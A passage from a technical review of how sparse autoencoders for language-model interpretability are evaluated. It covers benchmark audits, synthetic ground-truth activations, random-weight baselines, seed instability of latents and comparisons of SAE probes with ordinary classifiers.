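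His test also assumes that more training makes an SAE better at what the score measures. Training minimizes reconstruction error at a given sparsity, which rewards absorption, so a BatchTopK SAE could get worse at separating concepts as it trains. In that case, SCR should fall. The sparser Matryoshka SAE, whose objective penalizes absorption, did improve slightly on SCR with ten latents. But absorption doesn't easily explain why TPP rises or falls over the same training run depending on how many latents the evaluation removes. The declines are a reason to suspect the scores, but we need data with known answers to tell whether the score is flawed or the SAE got worse.

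### Squared error separates SAEs best

To compare how well the scores distinguish the four SAEs, Chanin divided the spread between the SAEs' average scores by the random variation in each SAE's score from one checkpoint to the next. At a ratio of 1, picking the better SAE from a single checkpoint is roughly a coin flip.

| Score | Ratio |
|---|---|
| Squared error | 14.2 |
| sae-probes | 5.4–6.6 |
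| k-sparse probing | 2.8–4.2 |
| SCR, up to 20 latents | 3.5–3.9 |
| RAVEL | 2.6 |
| Interpretability score | 1.8 |
| TPP, 10 latents | between 1.1 and 1.6 |

Squared error has by far the highest ratio, although it is the score whose relevance SAEBench put in doubt. It is easier to measure than the others because it averages over a great many activations and needs no labels, probe or choice of latents. Two of the four SAEs also had twice as many active latents as the other two, which improves reconstruction almost automatically. A high ratio means that a score is steady and that the SAEs differ on it, but not that it measures how well they represent concepts.

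Researchers usually compare SAEs that are more alike than these four. Chanin therefore trained four Matryoshka SAEs that differed only in how many group sizes the training drew at random at each step, from one to four. He trained each variant from three random seeds and split the variance of every score into three parts:

$$\text{share}_{\text{variant}} = \frac{V_{\text{variant}}}{V_{\text{variant}} + V_{\text{seed}} + V_{\text{checkpoint}}}$$

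$V_{\text{variant}}$ is the variance between the variants' averages, $V_{\text{seed}}$ is the variance between training runs of one variant, and $V_{\text{checkpoint}}$ is the variance within a single run. In a simulation with pure noise, the share exceeded 0.20 in fewer than one in a thousand trials, so Chanin used 0.20 as the threshold for a reliable difference.

| Score | Variant | Training seed | Checkpoint |
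|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 0.39 | 0.00 | 0.61 |
| sae-probes, 5 latents | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.66 |
| RAVEL | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.49 |
| Interpretability score | 0.16 | 0.11 | 0.72 |
| TPP, 10 latents | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.77 |
| SCR, 10 latents | 0.09 | 0.45 | 0.46 |
| k-sparse probing, 1 latent | 0.05 | 0.71 | 0.24 |

Only seven of the 34 scores passed: squared error, explained variance, cosine similarity between the activation and its reconstruction, the share of latents that ever activate, sae-probes with one and with five latents, and RAVEL. Squared error, explained variance and cosine similarity measure nearly the same thing, so the seven passes amount to fewer than seven independent successes. Another twelve showed weak signs of a difference between variants, and fifteen showed none.

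The four variants may really be about equally good at everything except reconstruction. Even a perfect metric would then show no difference between them, and nobody knows their true order. The variance between training seeds is also ambiguous. It is noise for someone choosing a design, but different seeds produce different SAEs, so a score that separates them may reflect a real difference.

Squared error ranked the variants in the same order for all three seeds, with one group size best and four group sizes worst. This is expected, because each extra group adds a constraint that leaves the SAE less free to optimize the full reconstruction. With sae-probes and five latents, the variant with two group sizes was best for all three seeds. So the best variant depends on the score, even among the few scores that can separate these SAEs.

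### How much of the disagreement is noise

Chanin then compared the SAE rankings from different scores, leaving out scores with a ratio below 1. The average Spearman correlation between two scores was 0.44 on the four very different SAEs and 0.08 on the four similar ones. Probing with one latent and probing with ten, two settings of the same evaluation, correlated at −0.4 on the similar SAEs. A single correlation over four SAEs means little, but the averages cover hundreds of pairs of scores on one panel and over a hundred on the other.

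Low agreement can mean that two scores measure different qualities. It can also mean that both measure the same quality badly. A standard formula from statistics shows how much noise alone can lower a correlation:

$$\rho_{\text{observed}} \approx \rho_{\text{true}} \sqrt{r_A\, r_B}$$

Here $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the reliabilities of the two scores, meaning the share of each score's variance that repeating the measurement would reproduce. If two scores measured the same thing and each had a reliability of 0.2, their observed correlation would be only about 0.2. Chanin's correlation of 0.08 therefore doesn't prove that SAEBench's scores measure unrelated qualities, but it does mean that a researcher comparing similar SAEs can find a score to support almost any of them.

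Noise is a less convincing explanation for the reversals between whole designs. BatchTopK reconstructs only slightly better than Matryoshka, but reconstruction scores are very stable, and the gap between the two designs' absorption rates is very large, so that reversal would probably remain with better measurement.

### Artificial activations with a known dictionary

A score can be perfectly steady and still measure the wrong thing. Nobody knows the true features of a language model, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, replaced the model with a program that generates activations from features they chose themselves. The standard version, SynthSAEBench-16k, has 16,384 features, each of them a random direction $d_i$ of length 1 in a space of 768 dimensions. For every activation the program decides which features are on, draws a strength $c_i$ for each of those, and adds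 them up:

$$a = \sum_{i=1}^{16{,}384} c_i\, d_i + b$$

where $b$ is a constant vector and $c_i$ is 0 for features that are off. On average 34 features are on at once. A few are very common and most are rare, as with words in a language.

Most of the features (10,880) form 128 trees. A feature can be on only when its parent is on, and features with the same parent are never on together, much as "dog" and "bird" both imply "animal" but exclude each other. This creates the conditions for absorption. There are also far more features than dimensions, so their directions overlap. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate that they overlap about as much as a billion features would in a model the size of Gemma-2-2B.

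An SAE trains on the activations and never sees the directions. The recommended size is 4,096 latents, because SAEs for language models presumably also have fewer latents than the model has features. Two scores then compare the SAE with the truth. The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) pairs latents with features, one to one, so that their directions match as closely as possible, and averages the absolute cosine similarity of the pairs:

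$$\text{MCC} = \frac{1}{\min(L, N)} \sum_{(i,j)\,\in\,\text{pairs}} |w_j \cdot d_i|$$

with $w_j$ the direction of latent $j$, $L$ the number of latents and $N$ the number of features. The other score treats each latent as a detector for the feature it matches best and averages the detectors' $F_1$. A latent that points in exactly the right direction but activates too often helps MCC and hurts $F_1$, so the two can peak at different L0 values.

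Matryoshka SAEs had the best MCC and $F_1$ of the five designs that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained, despite poor reconstruction. Their average $F_1$ peaked at about 0.88, well below the 0.97 that ordinary probes reached with labels for the 4,096 most common features.

The Matching Pursuit SAE, which selects latents one at a time to fit whatever the reconstruction still lacks, had the best reconstruction of all but poor MCC and $F_1$. When the features shared fewer dimensions and overlapped more, the other designs reconstructed activations less well, while Matching Pursuit reconstructed them better and its MCC and $F_1$ fell. Apparently it used the accidental overlaps to fit activations with the wrong latents. In a language model, where the true features are unknown, this problem would have gone unnoticed and the better reconstruction would have looked like progress.

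### SCR, TPP and the perfect dictionary

For the audit, Chanin trained 35 SAEs on SynthSAEBench-16k, one for each of the five designs at seven L0 values, and built artificial versions of three evaluations. The probing tasks are to predict whether a certain feature is on, or whether a combination such as "feature 12 or feature 123" is on. The combinations represent human concepts that a model may store in pieces, as with capital and lowercase letters. The artificial TPP uses sibling features in place of professions, and the artificial SCR uses features from two different trees in place of profession and gender.

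He then computed the Spearman correlation of each score with the two ground-truth scores across the 35 SAEs:

| Score | Latents used | With MCC | With $F_1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probing, single features | 1 | 0.70 | 0.31 |
| Probing, single features | 16 | 0.49 | −0.22 |
| Probing, combinations | 16 | 0.87 | 0.51 |
| TPP | 10 | −0.03 | −0.69 |
| TPP | 500 | 0.60 | −0.49 |
| SCR | 10 | 0.65 | 0.41 |
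| SCR | 500 | −0.64 | −0.42 |

Chanin accepts a score if it tracks either MCC or $F_1$, which is a lenient rule. Sparse probing passes, but its scores saturate. With 16 latents, nearly every SAE detects single features with over 99% accuracy, even though the SAEs' MCC ranges from 0.56 to 0.79.

TPP with ten latents is uncorrelated with MCC and negatively correlated with $F_1$. As a control, Chanin ran it on features too rare for a 4,096-latent SAE to represent. The score should not reflect quality on these features, yet its correlation with MCC was higher (0.42).

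SCR is harder to judge. With ten latents its correlation is 0.65, about as good as single-feature probing's, but with 500 latents better SAEs score worse. Chanin also built a perfect dictionary from the 4,096 most common true features, with exactly the right activations, so its MCC and $F_1$ were both 1. On SCR with ten latents, it scored lower than 11 of the 35 trained SAEs.

The cause may be that the evaluation removes a fixed number of latents. In a perfect dictionary, a single feature takes up one latent, so if the evaluation removes ten, the other nine represent something else, perhaps the feature that the classifier is meant to keep. If an SAE spreads the unwanted feature over ten latents, the evaluation removes only latents for that feature. This would also explain why the correlation turns negative when the evaluation removes 500 latents. Chanin doesn't test this explanation.

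SCR also depends on details that shouldn't matter. In a one-seed run that included the perfect dictionary and some deliberately broken SAEs, its correlation with MCC fell from 0.79 to 0.54 when the probes trained on batches of 64 examples instead of 16. Chanin also reports that the correlation ranges from 0.90 to −0.10 when the artificial data has more variable feature strengths or more frequent features. This evidence is limited, because each variation used only five trained SAEs. Probing's correlation with MCC also dropped to 0.00 in one variation, which Chanin attributes to the way MCC happened to vary with L0 rather than to the probing score.

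### What remains of the case for Matryoshka SAEs

Matryoshka SAEs led on five of SAEBench's eight scores, and the audit weakens that evidence unevenly.

| Evidence | What the audit found about the score | How much is left |
|---|---|---|
| TPP | noisy, unrelated to the truth with 10 latents | almost nothing |
| SCR | partly follows MCC with few latents, but underrates a perfect dictionary | weak support |
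| k-sparse probing | follows MCC, little room for differences | a small but credible lead |
| RAVEL | very repeatable, no test against known answers | provisional support |
| Absorption | not tested | a large gap on an unaudited score |

Matryoshka SAEs' lead on SCR is not just reseeding noise. Chanin treats ten latents as the standard setting, but the main results in SAEBench use 20. With 20 latents, the Gemma Scope SAE scored 0.263 with a standard deviation of 0.008, so the smallest reliable difference is about 0.03, or 12% of the score. Karvonen and colleagues report a lead of 30 to 40%. The doubt is about whether what SCR measures is useful. For TPP with 20 latents, the smallest reliable difference (about 0.06) is larger than the score itself (0.045).

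The best new evidence is the lead of Matryoshka SAEs in MCC and $F_1$ on artificial data, which doesn't depend on any of the doubtful scores. With a few exceptions, the lead held when Chanin and Garriga-Alonso changed the correlations between features, how often features were active and the depth of the feature trees. At the lowest L0, Matryoshka SAEs did worse because many of their latents rarely activated. When feature strengths varied widely, a plain ReLU SAE had the best MCC.

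However, all of these variations kept the trees, which nested dictionaries are designed to handle. Bussmann and colleagues had already shown that their nested design recovers the true features of a small artificial tree where a standard SAE absorbs the general ones. Nested dictionaries showed no clear advantage on the chess and Othello networks, which were not designed to contain a hierarchy. The design therefore seems to be better when concepts are strongly nested, but how strongly they are nested in language models is an open question.

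The audit's reasoning is also partly circular. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue that their artificial data is realistic partly because it reproduces results from SAEBench, including the pattern of good probing and poor reconstruction in Matryoshka SAEs. The audit then uses the same data to judge SAEBench. The data also reproduces results from separate work, such as ordinary probes beating SAEs, which is some evidence of realism that doesn't rely on SAEBench. Still, the two benchmarks are not fully independent.

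### Scores the audit could not validate

Chanin could not run the interpretability score or RAVEL on artificial activations, because the interpretability score needs text and RAVEL needs a real language model. He tested them with a cruder check, shuffling the directions of a Gemma Scope SAE so that each latent kept its activations but got another latent's direction. RAVEL fell from 0.697 to 0.290, and SCR and TPP fell to about zero. The interpretability score stayed at 0.790, and both kinds of probing were also unchanged. These three evaluations use only the latents' activations, so they can't detect wrong directions.

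The audit omits the absorption score because it diagnoses one specific fault, and the unlearning score because it needs models trained for chat. It therefore doesn't show how noisy either score is compared with SCR. The training experiments and the shuffling test all use Gemma-2-2B, and the comparison of very different SAEs uses one training seed per SAE. The Matryoshka variants trained on only 300 million tokens, so their scores might still change with more training.

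Chanin thinks the suite can be repaired, and recommends more datasets per score, better training of the probes inside the evaluations, and a repeatable choice of latents. The success of sae-probes, which has the first two, supports him. *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* adds another safeguard for testing whether two training runs find the same dictionary. It reports every stability score next to the score random dictionaries would get. In some runs with limited computing power, reconstruction seemed to have converged while the similarity between the dictionaries was still within 1.5% of that random level.

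## Random baselines: high scores without learned concepts

In the 2026 audit, an SAE's interpretability score stayed the same after Chanin shuffled the directions of its latents. A score unaffected by this shuffling might also be high for a dictionary that learned very little. Researchers can check this with a random baseline, in which they replace trained values with random numbers and compute the usual scores. One group randomized the language model, and another randomized parts of the SAE.

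### Language models with random weights

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on the Pythia models, which have between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters, and on three kinds of randomized copy:

- a copy with random noise in place of every weight, where the noise has the same mean and variance as the trained weight matrix it replaces;
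- the same, but with the trained embeddings (the vectors that stand for words at the model's input and output) left in place;
- the model as it was before its training began.

As a control, they also fed the trained model fresh random noise in place of each word's embedding, so the same word never had the same vector twice.

Their interpretability score uses a task called fuzzing. The judge model reads a description of a latent and a text with some words marked, and decides whether the marked words are the ones that activate the latent. The score is the probability that the judge rates a correctly marked text above an incorrectly marked one, so guessing gives 0.5.

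On the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the interpretability scores for the trained network and the randomized copies overlapped, while the control scored close to 0.5. Explained variance was also much closer between the trained and randomized networks than between either and the control. Loss recovered can't be compared, because a random network predicts the next word very badly with or without an SAE. The smallest models showed a clearer difference, with relatively low scores for the randomized copies. This fits earlier work in which the score separated trained from random one-layer models.

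The interpretability score also did not reflect a large difference between SAEs. On the one-billion-parameter model, SAEs with a very small dictionary and only four active latents reconstructed activations much worse than the standard SAEs, but their interpretability scores were similar.

### Why random networks have latents that people can describe

One latent from the randomized 6.9-billion-parameter copies responds to "papers", another to "trainers" and another to "tasks". A random network turns the same word into a similar activation each time, so an SAE can give that word its own latent. The judge sees texts that all contain "papers", describes the latent correctly and predicts its activations well. The control removes the consistent link between words and vectors, and the control's scores drop to chance.

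Heap and colleagues offer a mathematical reason. Suppose each input is a sum of a few directions, $x = Dz$, with most entries of $z$ equal to zero. Multiplying by a random weight matrix $W$ gives

$$Wx = (WD)\,z$$

The directions are now the columns of $WD$, but the same few entries of $z$ are active, so the sparse structure is still there for an SAE to find. Real networks also contain nonlinear steps. In simulations with a small random network, these steps seemed to make the data look sparser, even when the input was unstructured noise. The researchers did not determine which effect matters more in language models.

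The judge is right about the "papers" latent, which does respond to "papers". But a high score doesn't show that the network learned something. Text is full of regular patterns, and a latent can respond to one of them whether or not training caused it to.

Heap and colleagues found that another measure does separate the two kinds of network. For each latent, they computed how widely its activation spreads over different tokens:

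$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log p_t$$

where $p_t$ is the share of the latent's total activation that falls on token $t$, measured over its strongest examples. A latent that responds only to "papers" has an entropy $H$ of 0, and one that responds equally to eight words has $\log 8 \approx 2.1$. In the trained networks, entropy rises from layer to layer. In the randomized copies it is generally lower and doesn't rise.

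Entropy can't replace the interpretability score, though, because the control's latents had consistently high entropy but followed no describable pattern. The trained network differs because some of its latents have both high entropy and a high interpretability score. These latents respond to many different words for a reason the judge can state, but an average over all latents hides them.

In the chess study by Karvonen, Wright and colleagues, SAEs did far worse on a network with random weights than on the trained one. Heap and colleagues suggest that useful concepts in chess aren't sparse in the way that words are. Chess also differs from text because a list of moves doesn't state where each piece stands, so a network has to work that out, whereas the word "papers" is already in the input. Scores based on concepts that the network has to compute should therefore be harder for a random network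 to match.

### Good reconstruction with most features missing

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, began with artificial activations. They drew 3,200 random directions in a space of 100 dimensions and built each activation from about 20 of them. The SAEs had 3,200 latents and a target L0 of 20, so both settings matched the truth. The researchers measured reconstruction by explained variance,

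$$\text{EV} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \mathbb{E}[x] \rVert_2^2}$$

and feature recovery by the cosine similarity between each true direction and the closest latent.

When all features were equally common, the BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs reached an explained variance of about 0.67. But the BatchTopK SAE had a close match (a cosine similarity above 0.8) for only 3 of the 3,200 features. The TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them, so it was possible to learn the features.

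In the more realistic version, the rarest features appeared about once in 316,000 activations and the most common about once in 16. All four designs had an explained variance of about 0.71, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others only 7 to 9%. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most common ones. With the frequencies the researchers used, the most common 9% of features account for roughly 59% of all feature activations, so an SAE can explain much of the variance without representing the rest. Whether recovering 9% of the features is a failure depends on the purpose, but it would be a serious one for somebody looking for a rare concept, such as a model's knowledge of one toxin.

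This experiment shows that a given level of explained variance doesn't guarantee recovery, but it doesn't show that better reconstruction always comes with worse features. When Korznikov and colleagues ran the same four designs on SynthSAEBench with an L0 of 20, the designs ranked in the same order by explained variance as by recovery, with TopK first and Matryoshka last. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found the opposite for Matryoshka SAEs on the same benchmark, so the ranking of designs on artificial data seems to depend on the training setup and the measure of recovery.

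### SAEs with frozen random parts

Korznikov and colleagues built three baselines for real language models by restricting what an SAE could learn in its encoder matrix $W_E$ or decoder matrix $W_D$.

- The frozen-decoder SAE has random directions that never change, and only the encoder learns.
- The frozen-encoder SAE has a random encoder matrix, and it learns only the activation thresholds and the decoder.
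- The soft-frozen SAE starts with random directions and can move each one only as long as its cosine similarity with the starting direction stays at 0.8 or more.

They trained these baselines and ordinary SAEs on 500 million tokens, mostly with activations from layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. These are the averages over three runs for the BatchTopK design with an L0 of 160:

| SAE | Explained variance | Probing, 1 latent | Probing, 5 latents | RAVEL |
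|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

For the interpretability score, the judge saw 50 texts that activate a latent and 50 that don't, so guessing would score 0.5. The fully trained SAE scored 0.90 and the soft-frozen one 0.88. With the frozen encoder, only about 30% of the latents scored above 0.7.

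Korznikov and colleagues conclude that their baselines match trained SAEs. They cite baseline scores of 0.69 against 0.72 for trained SAEs on probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 on RAVEL, which tests changing one fact while preserving others. But these two results come from different baselines, and no single baseline matches the trained SAE on every test. The frozen-decoder SAE nearly matches it on probing but is far behind on RAVEL, while the soft-frozen SAE ties it on RAVEL but is 0.06 behind on probing.

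Their own significance tests show the same thing. They cover 30 comparisons between trained and frozen SAEs, across two SAE designs, five kinds of frozen SAE and three model layers. The trained SAE was significantly better than the frozen one in all 30 on explained variance, 21 on probing with one latent and 20 on RAVEL. Tests with three runs per SAE can easily miss a real difference, so the remaining comparisons aren't evidence that the two perform equally well.

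Outside layer 12, RAVEL scores also left little room for a difference between the trained SAE and the baselines. In layer 19 of Gemma-2-2B, the trained BatchTopK SAE scored 0.512 and the baselines scored between 0.491 and 0.509. An SAE that changes nothing gets about 0.5, so the baselines came close because the trained SAE hardly improved on that.

### What the frozen SAEs could still learn

The random baselines are still partly trained. In the frozen-decoder SAE, the encoder is trained on 500 million tokens and determines which texts activate each latent. Probing and the interpretability score depend only on those activations, so a high score on either doesn't show that an untrained dictionary can do well. The frozen encoder is a fairer baseline for these two scores, and it did clearly worse on both.

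The soft-frozen decoder also has more freedom than a cosine similarity of 0.8 might suggest. Two random directions in Gemma-2-2B's 2,304-dimensional space usually have a cosine similarity of about 0.02 in size, so they are almost perpendicular. If $r$ is a latent's random starting direction and $y$ is the direction of a real concept, the SAE can learn

$$d = 0.8\,r + 0.6\,y$$

This vector has length 1 and meets the constraint, but its cosine similarity with the concept is 0.6, about thirty times the typical value for a random direction. Korznikov and colleagues correctly calculate that a given concept has essentially no chance of having a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with any starting direction. That rules out a close match, but a partial match is still possible.

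Their test of stricter limits fits this explanation. The RAVEL score fell from 0.728 with a limit of 0.80 to 0.712 with 0.90 and 0.681 with 0.95, and it was 0.562 when the directions couldn't move at all. The score for probing with one latent hardly changed, at 0.659, 0.639, 0.637 and 0.669 in the same order. The RAVEL score therefore depends on how much the directions can learn, while the one-latent probing score doesn't. Chanin's shuffling test gave the same result.

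Korznikov and colleagues found evidence that trained directions stay close to their random start for a while. After 5% of training, one JumpReLU SAE had an explained variance of 0.80, compared with 0.86 at the end, and most of its directions had barely moved. Good reconstruction evidently comes before most of the directions are learned. The researchers criticize how people evaluate SAEs but don't reject SAEs themselves. Their advice to train frozen versions of every new design and report the gap for each score is sensible, although SCR, TPP, absorption and unlearning still need the same test.

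### A different random seed gives different latents

If an SAE found the network's true features, two training runs should find the same ones. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs on identical data in the same order and changed only the random starting weights. They paired the latents of two SAEs by cosine similarity, as in the *Archetypal SAE* study, but once for the encoders and once for the decoders. A latent counts as shared if it has the same partner in both pairings, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

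Two SAEs with 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B shared only 30% of their latents. For SAEs with 32,000 latents on Pythia-160M, the figure was 42%. Even when nine Pythia SAEs were compared instead of two, about 35% of the latents in a typical SAE still had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Overlap was lower for larger SAEs, higher after longer training, and higher for ReLU SAEs than for TopK SAEs.

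A latent that appears in only one run can still have a good description. In one SAE, a latent for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases had an interpretability score of 0.865. The latent matched to it in the other SAE responded to characters inside longer words, and the two had a similarity of 0.10. On average, though, latents that appeared in more runs were easier to describe.

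Different dictionaries can reconstruct activations equally well because the same space has many sets of directions. For any rotation matrix $R$,

$$UV^{\top} = (UR)(VR)^{\top}$$

since $RR^{\top}$ is the identity matrix. In four dimensions, for example, one dictionary could consist of the four axes and another of $\tfrac12(1,1,1,1)$, $\tfrac12(1,1,-1,-1)$, $\tfrac12(1,-1,1,-1)$ and $\tfrac12(1,-1,-1,1)$. Every vector in one has a cosine similarity of 0.5 in size with every vector in the other, so no pair would count as shared, although the two dictionaries cover exactly the same space. Sparsity rules out many rotations, because a rotated code usually needs more active latents, but it apparently doesn't leave just one solution.

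Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found something similar in real SAEs. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on GPT-2 and checked how often each latent reappeared in the others. The average was about 75%, partly because they used a looser matching rule and smaller dictionaries than Paulo and Belrose. Most latents reappeared either in nearly every run or in almost none. The unstable latents differed between runs, but together they lay in a lower-dimensional subspace that was similar across runs.

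Gerasimov and colleagues argue that the unstable latents don't matter much. They removed random sets of stable latents and sets of unstable latents four times as large, to compensate for the unstable ones being active less often. Removing the stable latents hurt reconstruction and next-word prediction far more. The word "substring" also appeared in 38.9% of descriptions of unstable latents, compared with 11.3% for stable ones.

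This weakens the conclusion that most of an SAE is arbitrary, at least for GPT-2. It is less reassuring for someone looking for a rare concept, because a latent that is seldom active has little effect on average loss even when it matters greatly for a few inputs. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) also point out in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, that stability does not prove a latent is meaningful. A "papers" latent from a random network might well reappear in every run. Some researchers still propose consistency across runs as a criterion for judging SAEs.

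### Similar scores from a hundredth of the data

Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, varied the amount of training data instead of the seed. They trained four SAE designs on three language models with 5, 25 or 50 million tokens and compared them with versions trained on 500 million. Reconstruction, probing and TPP scores were close to the 500-million-token results with far less data, and the interpretability score was sometimes higher with less data.

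The latents themselves took much longer to settle. For SAEs on Gemma-2-2B, these are the shares of latents that matched one in the 500-million-token version, by the rule of Paulo and Belrose:

| Training tokens | BatchTopK | ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 2.2% | 28.4% |
| 25 million | 16.9% | 41.1% |
| 50 million | 28.9% | 47.3% |

The 2.2% figure makes the 5-million-token SAE look more different than it is. Matching by encoder and matching by decoder gave the same partner for two-thirds of its latents, but the similarity was usually below the 0.7 needed to count as a match, and this cutoff makes a gradual improvement look sudden.

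Ghosh and colleagues didn't compare two SAEs that were each trained on 500 million tokens with different seeds. Such a pair might share only 30 or 40% of its latents, so it is hard to say how much of the remaining difference is due to the data. Two of their three printed example pairs also have the same index in both SAEs, which suggests the runs started from the same random weights. That would make the overlap higher than for independent runs. The similar scores are also weak evidence of equal quality, since TPP is one of the scores Chanin found unreliable.

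They also prove that enough data leads to the same features, but the proof assumes that all optimal dictionaries are the same apart from the order of their latents. The seed experiments give reason to doubt that assumption.

The choice of data also made the scores disagree. When Ghosh and colleagues picked activations that were as different from each other as possible, the interpretability score was higher than with random picks in 79% of comparisons, but reconstruction was worse because the selection contained too many unusually large activations.

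### One description for many latents

A good description may also fit latents other than the one it was written for. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (McCann, 2026) examined a large public collection of human-written labels for SAE latents and found that 82.1% of the latents have labels that also fit other latents. If two latents both respond to punctuation, one at the ends of sentences and the other inside lists, "punctuation" may predict each of them well. A score that tests one latent at a time can't detect this overlap. Some of the overlap may come from annotators writing short labels, so a high rate doesn't prove that the latents themselves are redundant.

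McCann proposes discrimination scoring, which tests whether a description can tell a latent apart from others. This would catch vague labels but wouldn't solve the problem Heap and colleagues found. The description "the word papers" separates its latent from nearly all others, but that latent can come from a network that has learned nothing.

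## Probing: SAE latents against ordinary classifiers

Most of the evidence so far compares SAEs with other SAEs, or with versions that have random parts, so it doesn't show whether latents are any better than the tools researchers already had. Classification is a good test of this, because ordinary probes take little compute to train and anyone can check which method labels more new texts correctly.

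### Why latents might make better classifiers

A linear probe on a large language model learns a weight for each of several thousand entries in the activation. With only twenty labeled emails, countless sets of weights separate spam from other mail perfectly, and many of them rely on coincidental patterns in those emails. If most of the spam in the training set ends in exclamation marks, the probe may learn to detect exclamation marks instead of spam.

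A probe on 16 latents has only 16 weights to fit. If the latents match concepts, those whose activations differ most between spam and other mail should relate to spam. A researcher can also read the latents' descriptions and drop one that responds to exclamation marks. SAE probes should therefore need fewer examples and work better on unfamiliar kinds of text.

An SAE computes its latents from the activation, so they can't contain any information the activation lacks, and they usually lose some. With plenty of clean training data, an ordinary probe should therefore do better. Any advantage for SAEs should appear when the training data is scarce, noisy or different from the texts the probe is later used on.

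### The test on 113 datasets

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) looked for that advantage in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* They collected 113 datasets with yes-or-no labels, for tasks such as recognizing front-page headlines, ungrammatical sentences, spam and sentences that follow logically from others. For each text, they took the activation at the last token in layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, a Google model with nine billion parameters, and encoded it with SAEs from Gemma Scope.

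Their SAE probes were $k$-sparse logistic regressions with $k$ set to 16 or 128. They used three dictionary sizes, from 16,000 to a million latents, and picked the SAE with the highest L0 at each size because denser SAEs gave better probes.

The competitors worked on the full activation:

- logistic regression;
- logistic regression on the activation's principal components;
- k-nearest neighbors, which gives a text the label of the most similar training texts;
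- XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees;
- small neural networks.

Kantamneni and colleagues measured each probe by its AUC, the probability that it scores a random positive example above a random negative one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

They called their comparison a "quiver of arrows". For each dataset, they chose the method with the best AUC on validation data and recorded its AUC on separate test data. They did this once with only the ordinary methods $P$ to choose from, and once with the SAE probes added:

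$$\Delta = \text{AUC}^{\text{test}}_{P\,\cup\,\text{SAE}} - \text{AUC}^{\text{test}}_{P}$$

$\Delta$ is how much someone would gain from having SAE probes available, and it can be negative. Suppose the best ordinary probe scores 0.90 on validation data and 0.88 on test data, and an SAE probe scores 0.91 and 0.86. The procedure picks the SAE probe because its validation score is higher, so $\Delta$ is 0.86 − 0.88 = −0.02.

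When data is mislabeled or shifted, validation data is a poor guide to test data, so in these cases they compared logistic regression directly with a single SAE probe.

| Conditions | What varied | Effect of SAE probes |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | nothing; up to 1,024 training examples | slight loss |
| Scarce data | 2 to 1,024 training examples | no meaningful gain at any size |
| Unbalanced classes | 5% to 95% positive examples | no meaningful gain at any ratio |
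| Wrong labels | 0 to 50% of the training labels flipped | no meaningful gain at any level |
| Shifted test data | 8 datasets with translated, altered or harder test texts | often worse than logistic regression |

Under standard conditions, the procedure chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets. In the harder conditions it chose one for up to 40, although ties went to the SAE probe, which inflates this number when there are few examples. Even so, the procedure did not benefit from SAEs on average.

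The comparison may be slightly unfair to SAEs, since each extra probe is another chance to do well on the validation data by luck. But when Kantamneni and colleagues compared the two kinds of probe directly, logistic regression still did better on average in all conditions, even though they had chosen $k$ and the SAEs partly from test results, which would favor the SAE probes.

Experiments on Llama-3.1-8B gave similar results but didn't include the shifted data. However, the SAE for that model had an L0 of only 55, and sparser SAEs had made worse probes on Gemma.

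### A latent for "living room" that misses French

The failures on shifted data are the most surprising, because a latent for the right concept should be less sensitive to how a text is written. One task was to recognize texts containing the phrase "living room". A latent described as "mentions of living rooms or parlors in houses or apartments" had an AUC of 0.99 on English texts but only 0.64 on French translations. Kantamneni and colleagues translated the phrase into 15 languages and found that the latent was most active on the English version and inactive on the French one.

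As with the holes that feature absorption leaves, an interpretability score would probably miss this problem.

They also checked whether the probes relied on irrelevant latents. On three tasks, a language model ranked eight latents by how relevant their descriptions were. Dropping the lowest-ranked latents raised the AUC on shifted data by 0.024 and 0.052 on two tasks and didn't help on the third. These gains were small compared with the loss from the shift. On the "living room" task, the language model ranked a latent for scientific equipment last, but that latent had the highest AUC of the eight on French text (0.648).

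SAE probes did better on CoLA, a collection of sentences labeled as grammatical or not. One latent seemed to respond to ungrammatical text, and many of the sentences where it disagreed with the labels were ungrammatical. A majority vote of three language models contradicted 25% of the labels. On those sentences, the single latent was the most accurate classifier, followed by the 128-latent probe. Logistic regression was much less accurate, presumably because it had learned the labeling mistakes.

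All the classifiers were about equally accurate on the whole dataset, so the latent must have done worse on the correctly labeled sentences. The result also differs from the experiment with flipped labels, where SAE probes showed no advantage. One possible reason is that those labels were flipped at random, while the mistakes in CoLA may follow a pattern.

### Newer SAEs with little or no gain

Newer SAE designs improved reconstruction but did not clearly make better probes, which suggests that reconstruction is not a good guide to usefulness. Kantamneni and colleagues compared eight designs released between October 2023 and December 2024, from the original ReLU SAE to Matryoshka, using SAEs that the SAEBench researchers had trained on Gemma-2-2B. For each design, they took the best average AUC over all L0 values. Newer designs scored slightly higher, but the trend was not statistically significant,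 and individual SAEs differed by considerably more.

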